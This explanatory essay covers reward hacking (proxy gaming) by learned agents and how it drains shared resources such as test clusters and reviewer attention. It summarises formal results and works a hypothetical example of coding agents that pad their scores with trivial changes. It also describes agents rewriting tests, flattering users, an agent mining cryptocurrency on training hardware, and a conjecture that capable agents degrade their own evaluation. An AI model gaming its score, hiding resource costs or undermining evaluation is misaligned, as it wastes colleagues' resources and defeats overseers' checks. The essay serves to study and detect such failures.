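# Proxy gaming and the depletion of shared resources by learned agents

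## Proxies, hidden costs and shared resources

Developers build a learned agent by running it many times, scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Whether the agent plays a racing game or writes software, the score stands in for something harder to measure. A software team wants code that works, that colleagues can maintain and that costs a reasonable amount to produce, but the score in training may be just the number of automated tests the code passes. If the score leaves out the computing time and human attention that the agent uses, training does nothing to limit their use, and less is left for other people who need the same machines or the same colleagues' help.

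The proxy is the measured score that designers use to train, select or reward an agent. The true objective is what the designers want, including the outcomes and costs that the proxy leaves out. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that lower the true objective. Machine-learning papers mostly call this reward hacking, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list specification gaming and reward overoptimization among the related terms. Proxy gaming requires no bad intent and is older than machine learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, open with the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and ignored the track. They also cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

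Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It does not predict when this will happen or how bad the damage will be.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned part of the observation into a definition. A policy is a rule that fixes, for every situation, which action an agent takes or with what probability. Write P(π) for the average total score that a policy π earns, and T(π) for the average total it earns on the true objective. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

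P(π′) > P(π) while T(π′) < T(π).

Moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since a higher score never goes with fewer clean rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns one point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, though the owner would prefer the two. Their rough rule of thumb from such cases is that omissions do no harm as long as everything left out, taken together, does not outweigh any single thing the score counts. This standard is hard to meet when a score leaves out resource use, because a colleague's lost afternoon can easily outweigh the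 small gain of one more passing test.

For larger sets of policies, almost no omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues studied agents that act with some randomness and whose action probabilities training can shift slightly in any direction. They proved that a proxy for such an agent is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, except in cases where the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score. A policy's value on either measure is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each measure has one direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises its proxy score and lowers its true one. The problem remains even among policies that already score well.

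If the policies come from a finite list, however, a proxy can rank some of them as equal when the true objective does not, without reversing any of the true objective's rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this result holds only if the action frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on one line, a condition the original statement omitted. It also recovered the main theorem as a special case of a more general one.

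These proofs show only what could happen. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking, because training may never find the harmful policy. Their definition is also strict enough to count harmless cases as hackable. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dish-washing score hackable, though nobody expects an agent to find that policy. For experimental evidence they cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings, though this is not an estimate of how often a score designed in good faith will fail.

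Judging whether a running system has become worse also requires a baseline. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. They count the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw's definition is also closer to what an operator can check, since the reference policy can be last month's agent.

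Whether maximising a proxy lowers true value can depend on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows this with a small model in which true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and limited means force a trade-off between them. Maximising the proxy drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a clear loss from a start of three units each, a total of six, but a slight gain from a start of two units each, a total of four, even though beauty vanishes in both cases. The exhaustion of something the score ignores is therefore a warning, but proving proxy gaming requires showing that the true objective fell.

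### Shared, hidden, and limited in two ways

A resource is shared when several agents, tasks or people draw on a limited supply of it. Economists call such a resource rival because, in the words of the textbook *Ecological Economics Principles and Applications*, use by one person "reduces the amount available for everyone else". Compute clusters and review teams are rival, unlike the light of a street lamp. They are also excludable, meaning that whoever runs them can refuse access, and any scheme of caps or charges depends on that power.

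A resource is hidden when the proxy includes neither its use nor its condition, even if both are recorded elsewhere. For example, a cluster's scheduling software may log every machine-hour to the second, but the cluster is still a hidden resource if the proxy doesn't use the log. Economists have a theory of which unmeasured tasks people neglect when they are rewarded according to a proxy, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents.

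Limited supply takes two forms. A stock is an amount that shrinks when people overuse it and may regrow, like the fish in a lake. A capacity is available at a limited rate, and unused capacity can't be saved. Ecological economists, following Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, make nearly the same distinction between "stocks" and "funds", which one textbook in the field explains with a pizzeria. The ingredients are a stock, so enough for a thousand pizzas can be used in one night or spread over a thousand nights. The cook is a fund. He can make only a few pizzas in an evening, and resting for six nights doesn't let him make a week's worth on the seventh.

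A cluster that stands idle on Sunday has no extra machine-hours on Monday, so an agent's total use over a month is a poor measure of the harm it causes. Using a hundred machine-hours may delay a release at ten on Monday morning but affect nobody at three in the morning. For a lake, the total catch is a much better measure of harm.

A capacity can itself deteriorate. The textbook describes funds as "worn out, not used up". Georgescu-Roegen's own theory ignored this wear by assuming that production leaves workers and tools unchanged. Kurz and Salvadori (2003), in *Fund–flow versus flow–flow in production theory*, objected that production over any length of time also yields tired workers and partly worn-out tools, and that an analysis should count these as outputs. *Natural Capital* (2012) describes a fund as a particular arrangement of stocks. For example, a forest that regulates water is an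 arrangement of plants, animals, water and soil, and it stops providing that service if enough of its trees are removed.

Human review combines these forms. Reviewers' hours on duty are a capacity. Their attention is more like a stock that refills quickly, since fatigue depletes it over a shift and rest restores it. Their skill changes more slowly, but they can lose it over months of approving work they have barely read, and a few days of rest will not restore it.

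### Five coding agents, one cluster, two reviewers

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a software team runs five coding agents. Their score is the number of code changes they submit that pass the automated tests. The agents and the team's human engineers share a test cluster that supplies 1,000 machine-hours a day. Two reviewers read changes before they go into the product, and together they can read 40 a day carefully.

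Tests are a common score because a program can check them without human judgement. However, Wang and colleagues warn that such signals are narrow, and they describe agents that rewrite the tests to pass. The problem in the example arises even though every test stays intact and every counted change really passes.

At the start, each agent submits eight changes a day, all of which the team wants. Each change takes 20 machine-hours to test, so the agents use 800 machine-hours a day and leave 200 for the engineers, who need all 200. The reviewers read all 40 changes properly. Further training on the score then leads each agent to submit eight additional small changes a day that nobody asked for, such as renamed variables or a second copy of an existing test. These pass easily, and each takes four machine-hours to test.

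| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests (the score) | 40 | 80 |
| Changes that the team wants | 40 | 40 |
| Machine-hours the agents use | 800 | 960 |
| Machine-hours left for the engineers | 200 | 40 |
| Wanted changes that reviewers read with care | 40 | 20 |

The last row assumes that reviewers keep to their careful pace and take changes in order of arrival, and that the two kinds of change arrive evenly mixed. For simplicity, it also counts a trivial change as one full reading, since reviewers must look at a change to learn that it is trivial. Forty changes go unread every day, so after a five-day week 200 are waiting, which is five days' work. The reviewers could instead spread the same attention over all 80 changes, which would clear each day's queue but give each change half the scrutiny.

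The score has doubled, but the rate of wanted, carefully read changes has halved, and the engineers are short of 160 machine-hours a day. The old and new policies are the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues describe in their definition.

### Diversion, congestion and damage

A shared resource can get worse for its other users through diversion, congestion or damage. The figures in the example already show diversion and congestion, and damage could come later.

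Diversion means that a resource goes to another use. The 160 machine-hours once used for the engineers' tests now go to tests on renamed variables. The machines work as well as before and are still fully in use. An agent can also divert a resource to something outside its assigned work, as in the ROME incident, when an agent in training used its processors to mine cryptocurrency.

Congestion means that others wait or get worse service. An engineer's test run that used to start at once now waits in a queue, and a change that someone wants waits behind trivial ones. Delay grows disproportionately as use nears a system's limit. Demand on this cluster now exceeds that limit, since the agents' 960 machine-hours and the 200 that the engineers need total 160 more than the cluster can supply in a day.

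Damage means the resource itself works less well. Agents that leave temporary files after each run can fill the cluster's disks until every job slows down. Reviewers who spend months skimming to keep up may become worse at finding faults.

An operator can often tell the routes apart by stopping the agents and watching how the resource recovers. Diverted machine-hours are available again immediately, while a queue takes longer to clear the larger the backlog. Damage lasts until somebody repairs it, and rebuilding a lost skill may take months of practice. Most of this doesn't show up on dashboards that report only utilisation, because the cluster in the example is fully busy both before and after the agents change their behaviour.

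### Gaming, side effects and mistakes

The same harm to a shared resource can have different causes. In proxy gaming, the behaviour that harms the resource also raises the agent's score, whereas a side effect harms the resource without raising the score. An ordinary mistake is a failure even under the proxy, such as a malformed command that launches every test run twice and delays the agent's own results.

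Skalse and colleagues' comparison of two policies cannot separate these cases. If an agent gets better at passing tests and, by coincidence, starts leaving temporary files on the disks, its new policy may well score higher than the old one and do worse on the true objective, even though the files added nothing to the score. Finding the cause requires a third policy, identical to the new one but without the harmful behaviour. Removing the trivial changes lowers the team's score from 80 back to 40, so those changes were gaming. Making the agents delete their temporary files leaves the score unchanged, so the files were a side effect. Correcting the malformed command frees machine time and, if anything, raises the score.

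In practice the third policy may be hard to construct, since removing one habit from an agent may change others. It is still worth trying, because further training affects each cause differently. Training strengthens gaming, tends to remove mistakes that lower the score, and can change side effects in either direction, since the score doesn't depend on them. A team that takes gaming for a mistake, and waits for a more capable agent to stop doing it, will probably see it get worse.

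A behaviour can also change from one kind to another. Suppose the leftover files happen to contain compiled code that makes an agent's next test run faster. Leaving files behind then raises the agent's score, and the next round of training will favour agents that leave more of them.

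## Predicting what an agent will sacrifice

The software team in the example found out what its agents were using up only when the review queue began to grow. Economists have long tried to predict such losses, because employers risk them whenever they pay people by a measure that covers only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe factory workers who earn a piece rate, a set sum for each item they make. If the employer can count the items but can't judge their quality, the workers have a reason to make more but worse items. If monitoring or a robust design keeps quality up, the piece rate can lead them to abuse shared equipment or skip its maintenance instead.

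### Why a reward draws effort away

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. For most of the article, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. The employer sees noisy signals of performance on some tasks, and pays a base sum plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. Higher pay for a measured task can increase total effort, but it also increases the pay a worker gives up by spending time on an unmeasured task.

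Their most striking result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous or attentive to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects those things entirely. The contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and the rest. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to attend only to speed, which makes the job worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even though punctuality is measurable and the contractor responds to money.

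This extreme outcome arises because an hour on either task is equally tiring. When work on one task makes another easier, rewarding the measured task can also improve the unmeasured one, so the best bonus is larger. An agent that learns to write simple code because simple code passes more tests may also make its changes easier to review.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, besides weakening rewards, an employer can restrict activities that compete with the neglected task, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The field evidence they cite is about how firms organise themselves. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory but doesn't directly show anyone neglecting a task.

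A fixed wage has no exact counterpart for an agent that learns only from its score, because the agent would learn nothing from a score that stayed the same whatever it did. The comparison is closer for agents built on language models, which can often do much of a job before anyone trains them on a particular score.

### Dividing an effort budget

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and tries to predict how severely an agent will neglect each quality of its output. The agent divides an effort budget B, its finite computation or work, among these qualities. Effort eᵢ on quality i produces an amount g(eᵢ) of that quality, with diminishing returns. The true weight wᵢ is the value the designers put on a unit of quality i. If the score measures that quality, the reward weight rᵢ is the amount a unit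 adds to the score.

The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' own values. The agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the score measures quality i

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight, vᵢ/wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and is higher for every measured one.

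The proof that unmeasured qualities get too little effort starts with the agent's best division of effort, assuming every quality gets some. The last unit of effort must add the same amount, m, to the weighted sum wherever it goes, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving it. The corresponding amount in the ideal division, which uses the true weights, is M. If g′ is the extra output from one more unit of effort, then vᵢg′ = m for the agent and wᵢg′ = M in the ideal division.

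Suppose an unmeasured quality got more effort than in the ideal division. Returns diminish, so its g′ would be smaller than in the ideal division, and m would have to be less than (1 − λ)M. No quality has an index below 1 − λ, so g′ would have to be smaller for every other quality too, and they would all get extra effort. But the ideal division already uses the whole budget, so effort can't rise everywhere. A similar argument rules out an unmeasured quality getting exactly the ideal amount.

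Wang and Huang require only that an agent's choices be consistent with such a sum, not that the agent compute it. They suggest testing this by varying the budget and how much of it each quality uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide among three qualities: passing tests, using little compute and being easy to review. The designers value these equally, so each has a true weight of 1, but the score measures only test results, with a reward weight of 1. If output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best division gives each quality effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight. When λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so effort divides in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1.

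| | Effort on passing tests | Effort on sparing compute | Effort on easy review | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| λ = 0.5 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| λ = 0.9 | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 |

At λ = 0.5 the agent halves its effort on saving compute and making its work easy to review, yet true value falls by only about 6%. The drop is small because the first units of effort on each quality provide most of the benefit and because the tests improve. A team that tracks only an overall rating could easily miss the change. At λ = 0.9 the agent nearly abandons both qualities, and true value falls by about 31%. These percentages depend on the square-root curve, which is only an illustration.

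In the same example, as the reward weight on tests falls towards zero, the three effective weights approach equality and the agent returns to the ideal split. This corresponds to the fixed wage and works here for a similar reason. The model fixes total effort in advance, so a weaker reward does not reduce that total. In real training, an agent given a weaker reward for passing tests would probably also pass fewer of them.

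The budget B belongs to the agent, and the model doesn't represent the shared cluster. "Sparing compute" means the effort the agent makes to use fewer machine-hours, for example by running only the tests that a change could affect.

### Turning the model into an assessment

Wang and Huang propose a procedure for assessing an agent before deployment:

1. List the qualities that matter for the task, drawing on experts, published work and users.
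2. Estimate the true weight of each, by asking people to choose between outputs or to score them.
3. Find the reward weight of each. If the designers have a reward model whose output they can differentiate, they can calculate how the score responds to each quality. Otherwise they can alter one quality at a time and watch the score.
4. Compute D for each quality, using 1 − λ for those the score doesn't measure.
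5. Rank the qualities by D. A high value signals a risk of too much effort and a low value a risk of too little.
6. Monitor the qualities at high risk, or change how the score treats them.
7. Anyone who accepts the paper's conjecture about very capable agents, described below, should also check whether the agent is near the level at which it would start to degrade its own evaluation.

For the software team, step 3 could be a simple test. An engineer takes a change that passes, makes a copy that behaves identically but uses ten times as many machine-hours, and submits both. If they get the same score, the reward gives no weight to compute. The team can repeat the test with a copy that is much harder to read.

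Other steps are harder. A resource that nobody lists in step 1 never gets an index. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but switching off the score doesn't remove habits the agent acquired while training on it. Their illustrations explain failures that researchers already knew about. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, the score gives user satisfaction too much weight and the agent learns to flatter. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

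A software library for studying reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), includes a version of the index with a different formula. Its user lists qualities and labels each test in an evaluation set with the qualities that the test targets. The library then calculates

D = 1 − (coverage of this quality) / (coverage of the best-covered quality).

A high value here means neglect, the reverse of the original index. If no test targets honesty, honesty gets a value of 1. This version is easier to use because it needs no estimate of λ or of true weights. However, the best-covered quality always scores 0, even if its coverage is poor. A trivial quality with no tests also gets the same value as a vital one, so somebody still has to judge which gaps in the evaluation matter.

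### Errors in the index

The central result is correct under the stated assumptions, but several of the claims that Wang and Huang base on it are not. Their Corollary 1 assumes that every quality has the same output curve, and it states that a measured quality gets more than the ideal effort if its D is above 1 and less if its D is below 1. A small change to the worked example contradicts this. Suppose λ is still 0.5 and the three true weights are still 1, but the score measures passing tests with a reward weight of 5 and tidy formatting with a weight of 1.2. Sparing compute remains unmeasured. The effective weights are then 3, 1.1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 86.0 units on tests, 11.6 on formatting and 2.4 on sparing compute. Formatting has a D of 1.1 but gets only about a third of its ideal 33.3 units.

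The correct threshold is m/M, the ratio of what the last unit of effort adds under the agent's weights to what it adds under the true ones. Here it is about 1.87. The heavy reward on tests raises the return that every other quality must match, and formatting does not reach it. The opposite error is also possible. If passing tests is the only measured quality and its reward weight is 0.8, its D is 0.9, yet it gets 61.8 units of effort.

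According to the same corollary, the quality with the higher D gets more effort, but this requires equal true weights, a condition the statement omits. Suppose an agent's output has two qualities, measured test results with a true weight of 1 and unmeasured security with a true weight of 3. With λ at 0.5 and a reward weight of 1, tests have a D of 1 and security has a D of 0.5, but security gets 69.2 units of effort and tests get 30.8. Security still gets less than its ideal share of 90 units. With square-root output, D correctly ranks the qualities by the ratio of actual to ideal effort, so a team can use it to decide where to look first.

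The prediction that an agent will neglect a hidden resource doesn't depend on either faulty claim. If sparing that resource is an unmeasured quality, it gets less than the ideal effort whenever both divisions of effort give every quality some. Without that condition, there may be no loss. For example, if one quality is so valuable that the designers would want the whole budget spent on it, a score that measures only that quality does no harm.

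The paper's claim to cover every evaluation system is also too broad. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the rewards in their own model also add up to a single number, and a single number that equalled true value would cause no distortion. The theorem concerns scores that leave some qualities out entirely, so it doesn't cover an overall judgement by a careful engineer who notices wasted machine time. Such judgements do require human attention.

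### More tools, and a conjecture about stronger agents

An agent that can use more tools can go wrong in more ways. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent uses it properly, and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. If every pair matters, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and a hundred tools bring at least 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

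They then conclude from their earlier theorem that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. The theorem proves only that some distortion exists at each level of coverage, and doesn't compare levels. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, measuring one of three equally valued qualities reduces true value by about 6%, while measuring one of a hundred reduces it by about 0.5%. A score that covers so little has little influence on the total, so the agent divides most of its effort much as the designers would like.

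This result assumes that λ and the reward weight stay the same as the number of qualities grows, and longer training on a narrow score could well raise λ. So the example shows that the share of qualities covered is not enough to predict the damage, but not that large tool sets are safe. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving the same base model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. For shared resources, a team could record machine-hours and review time per useful change as it adds tools.

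Everything so far assumes that the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the "Goodhart regime", in contrast to a "Campbell regime", where the agent spends some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that an agent shifts to the second regime when its effort budget passes a threshold, because further honest work brings diminishing returns and degrading the evaluation gains it more. They also conjecture that there may then be a range in which a more capable agent leaves its designers worse off. They call the argument a partial analysis because they haven't verified a condition needed for a full proof.

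A weaker version of the idea doesn't require the agent to act strategically. A more capable agent may simply write longer and more complex changes that reviewers find harder to judge. In that case, review becomes both slower and less accurate.

### From neglect to depletion

In the effort-budget model, an agent can neglect a quality but can't take anything away from other people, which the extra test runs in the software example did. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world directly, so an agent can increase what the score counts by depleting what the score omits.

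The state is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. A feasibility constraint limits how the attributes can be combined, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The proxy includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The agent moves step by step through feasible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

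Their first theorem is that if the state settles under this process, every unscored attribute ends at its lower bound. If an unscored attribute were still above its lower bound, the agent could improve the proxy by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed room to raise a scored one. This holds no matter how much people value the unscored attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation service that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The same arithmetic can describe a software team whose scored attributes are tests passed and features delivered, and whose unscored attributes are spare compute and spare reviewer attention. All four are in comparable units and have lower bounds of 0.

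Suppose the team starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), in that order, which is worth 16. The squares total 80, so the agent can improve some attributes without reducing others. The table shows one possible path, in which the agent treats the two scored attributes alike and the two unscored ones alike.

| Stage | Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
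| Free room used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For most of the early path, the proxy and true value rise together, and even the first sacrifice of compute and attention is worthwhile. Most of the damage comes at the end, where raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1, or about 1%, lowers true value by about 12% and uses up the last of the compute and attention. A team that checked only whether the score and the outcome had moved together so far would have seen no problem until halfway through.

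As in Neth's model, whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The same end state would be a gain from (2, 2, 2, 2), which is worth only 8.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily worse off. The main condition is that, for every level of true value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead either to something impossible or to something worth less than u. Then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute can fall below it, fully optimising the proxy leaves true value below u. The theorem also shows that without the condition on the feasible states, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

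Attributes therefore have to be able to become very bad before they reach their lower bounds. In the software example they can't, since every attribute stops at zero and true value can never be negative. Spare machine-hours do stop at zero in a real cluster, but the line of engineers waiting to use it can keep growing, and so can a backlog of unread changes. A team that expects its reviewers to clear that backlog one day should count it as a debt with no natural lower bound.

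To explain when trades go wrong, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the constraint that the increase uses. In the software example, this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, the scored attributes have a sensitivity of 0.25 and the unscored ones about 0.08, so moving resources from compute and attention to tests and features increases true value. The sensitivities are equal when all four attributes are at 5. By the time the state reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), spare compute and attention have seven times the sensitivity of the scored attributes, but the agent keeps moving resources to tests and features because the proxy hasn't changed.

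Sensitivity is easier to use than the theorem because a team that may not be able to write down its true objective can still ask whether an extra hour on the cluster is currently worth more to the agents or to the engineers. The answer changes as the resource runs down, so a judgement made before deployment will go out of date.

### Holding resources fixed, or changing the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies under the added assumption that true value and the constraint are smooth curves of a standard shape. In one, the agent must leave every unscored attribute where it started. Because the proxy weighs the scored attributes as the true objective does, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true value. In the software example, spare compute and attention stay at 6 each. They use 72 of the 100 units of room, so the agent can raise tests and features to 3.74 each, for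 a total of 19.5. This is half a unit below the maximum, but the team avoids a fall to 14.1.

This remedy assumes that somebody knows all the unscored attributes and can stop the agent from changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set may be large and unknown. The assumption is more realistic for a resource the team has already identified than for everything an agent might affect. For example, a team that knows its engineers need compute can reserve machine-hours for them. Other researchers have tried penalties for side effects (see "Charging an agent for the resources it uses"). Holding an attribute fixed also preserves a bad starting level, so engineers who are already short of compute stay short.

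The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, people look at the current state and build a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities. The agent improves these for a while, and people stop it or revise the proxy before it goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value rises at each step, as long as the updates come often enough and the attributes still differ in sensitivity.

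The guarantee holds only if the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unscored attribute only to raise a scored one. An inefficient agent could use up a large amount of reviewer attention for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The only strategy with a guaranteed result would then be to switch the agent off immediately, which gains nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover side effects or mistakes, such as leftover temporary files that fill a cluster's disks without raising the score.

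Updating the proxy also requires people who can see the whole state, judge the sensitivities correctly and change the agent's objective without interference. The agent must also not change the world much between updates, so if it works twice as fast, people have to update the proxy twice as often.

These updates use human attention, which may be one of the resources that the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't account for this attention, though their remedy requires it. In the software example, the team can gain at most 4 units from its starting point, so ten updates that each took 0.4 units of reviewer attention would cancel the whole gain. The remedy is most demanding when agents are fast and reviewers are already overloaded, so a team has to plan it together with the limits on reviewers' time, which "Measuring and allocating human review" covers.

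In theory, combining the remedies works better than using either alone. At each update, the proxy includes only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Trades between the two move resources to where they are worth more, until every sensitivity is equal. In the example, this leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. The combined method demands even more of the people in charge, who must identify the right pair at each update and keep the other attributes fixed.

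### The same score with a stronger agent

The software team should have stopped its agent halfway along the path, when the proxy was at 10. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result of this kind. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how an agent brought them about, such as a count of passed tests. Their baseline is the best result available from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. Such a policy achieves little, but it is also not competent enough to do great harm.

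Under Goldilocks' Law, whatever the limit on how much information a proxy can carry about what the designers want, some proxy within that limit can take a sufficiently constrained agent above the baseline. The constraint is a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the baseline policies. The result also requires some chance that these policies, which look equally good in advance, turn out to differ in quality. It establishes that a suitable proxy and degree of constraint exist, but it doesn't show how to find them, and the gain could be small.

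Marklund and colleagues prove that an unconstrained agent can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy carries at least a certain number of bits of information about the true objective. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold that is no higher than the baseline. When a proxy carries less information than required and the conditions of both theorems hold, it can benefit a limited agent but would lead an unconstrained one to catastrophe.

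How much information is enough depends on values that nobody has measured. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as the average result of optimising an unrelated goal gets closer to worthless, and the other grows as particular outcomes become harder for even a capable agent to bring about. Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5, the figure that summarises results from unrelated goals is 0.01, and even a capable agent can achieve any particular outcome at most one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is an attainable amount. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme cases. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

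The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption to allow identical values within groups of similar outcomes, and argues that the required information would still be very large. Neither version reflects how much a person can infer about a new situation from familiar ones.

In practice, developers constrain agents by keeping their behaviour close to that of the model they started from, or by ending training early. Both methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve. Marklund and colleagues would prefer an objective that people keep updating while the agent works, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. Until someone answers that question, a team that replaces its coding agents with stronger ones can't assume the new agents will behave well just because the old ones did under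 the same score.

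## Detecting losses that the score does not show

When a software team replaces its coding agents with stronger ones, a rising score is no evidence that the test cluster and the reviewers are coping. The team has to measure those separately, in roughly this order:

1. List the resources the agents draw on, including those that nobody pays for by the unit, such as colleagues' time.
2. Meter each resource with tools that the agents can't alter.
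3. Record a baseline before the agents change.
4. Track how much of each resource the agents use for every result that people want.
5. Audit a random sample of results.
6. If use per result rises, run experiments to find the cause.

### Why training dashboards can miss the loss

A training dashboard typically shows the score, the training loss (the quantity the learning algorithm reduces) and results on some benchmark problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* how a score can keep improving while quality falls. They studied language models trained against a reward model, which is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of answers. Smaller reward models trained on those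 labels served as proxies.

As Gao and colleagues optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the score from the large "gold" model rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

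R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher-scoring answers, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 5 and has lost all its gains by d = 10. A developer who sees only the proxy score and d can't locate the peak, since both rise before and after it, and estimating α and β requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it does more than describe data they had already seen.

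These experiments used GPT-3 models, and their measure of true quality was also a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls them the closest earlier empirical work to its own, and notes that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for the general problem, in which a system is failing, its measurements look the same as those of a healthy system, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental if the operators could add a measurement that would expose the failure, and structural if no available signal would. For example, a team that ignores its scheduler's log of machine-hours has incidental blindness, which it can fix by reading the log.

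Proxy gaming is one of Bajaj's four examples from training. Another is a bug in a widely used open-source training library, which used an average over a whole sequence where the calculation needed a separate value for each token. The loss fell and the reward rose as usual, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Normal loss and reward curves therefore don't rule out ordinary mistakes either. Bajaj also classifies 53% of 36 public incidents with deployed systems as silent, but incidents that reach court files and news reports are a poor guide to how often silent failures happen.

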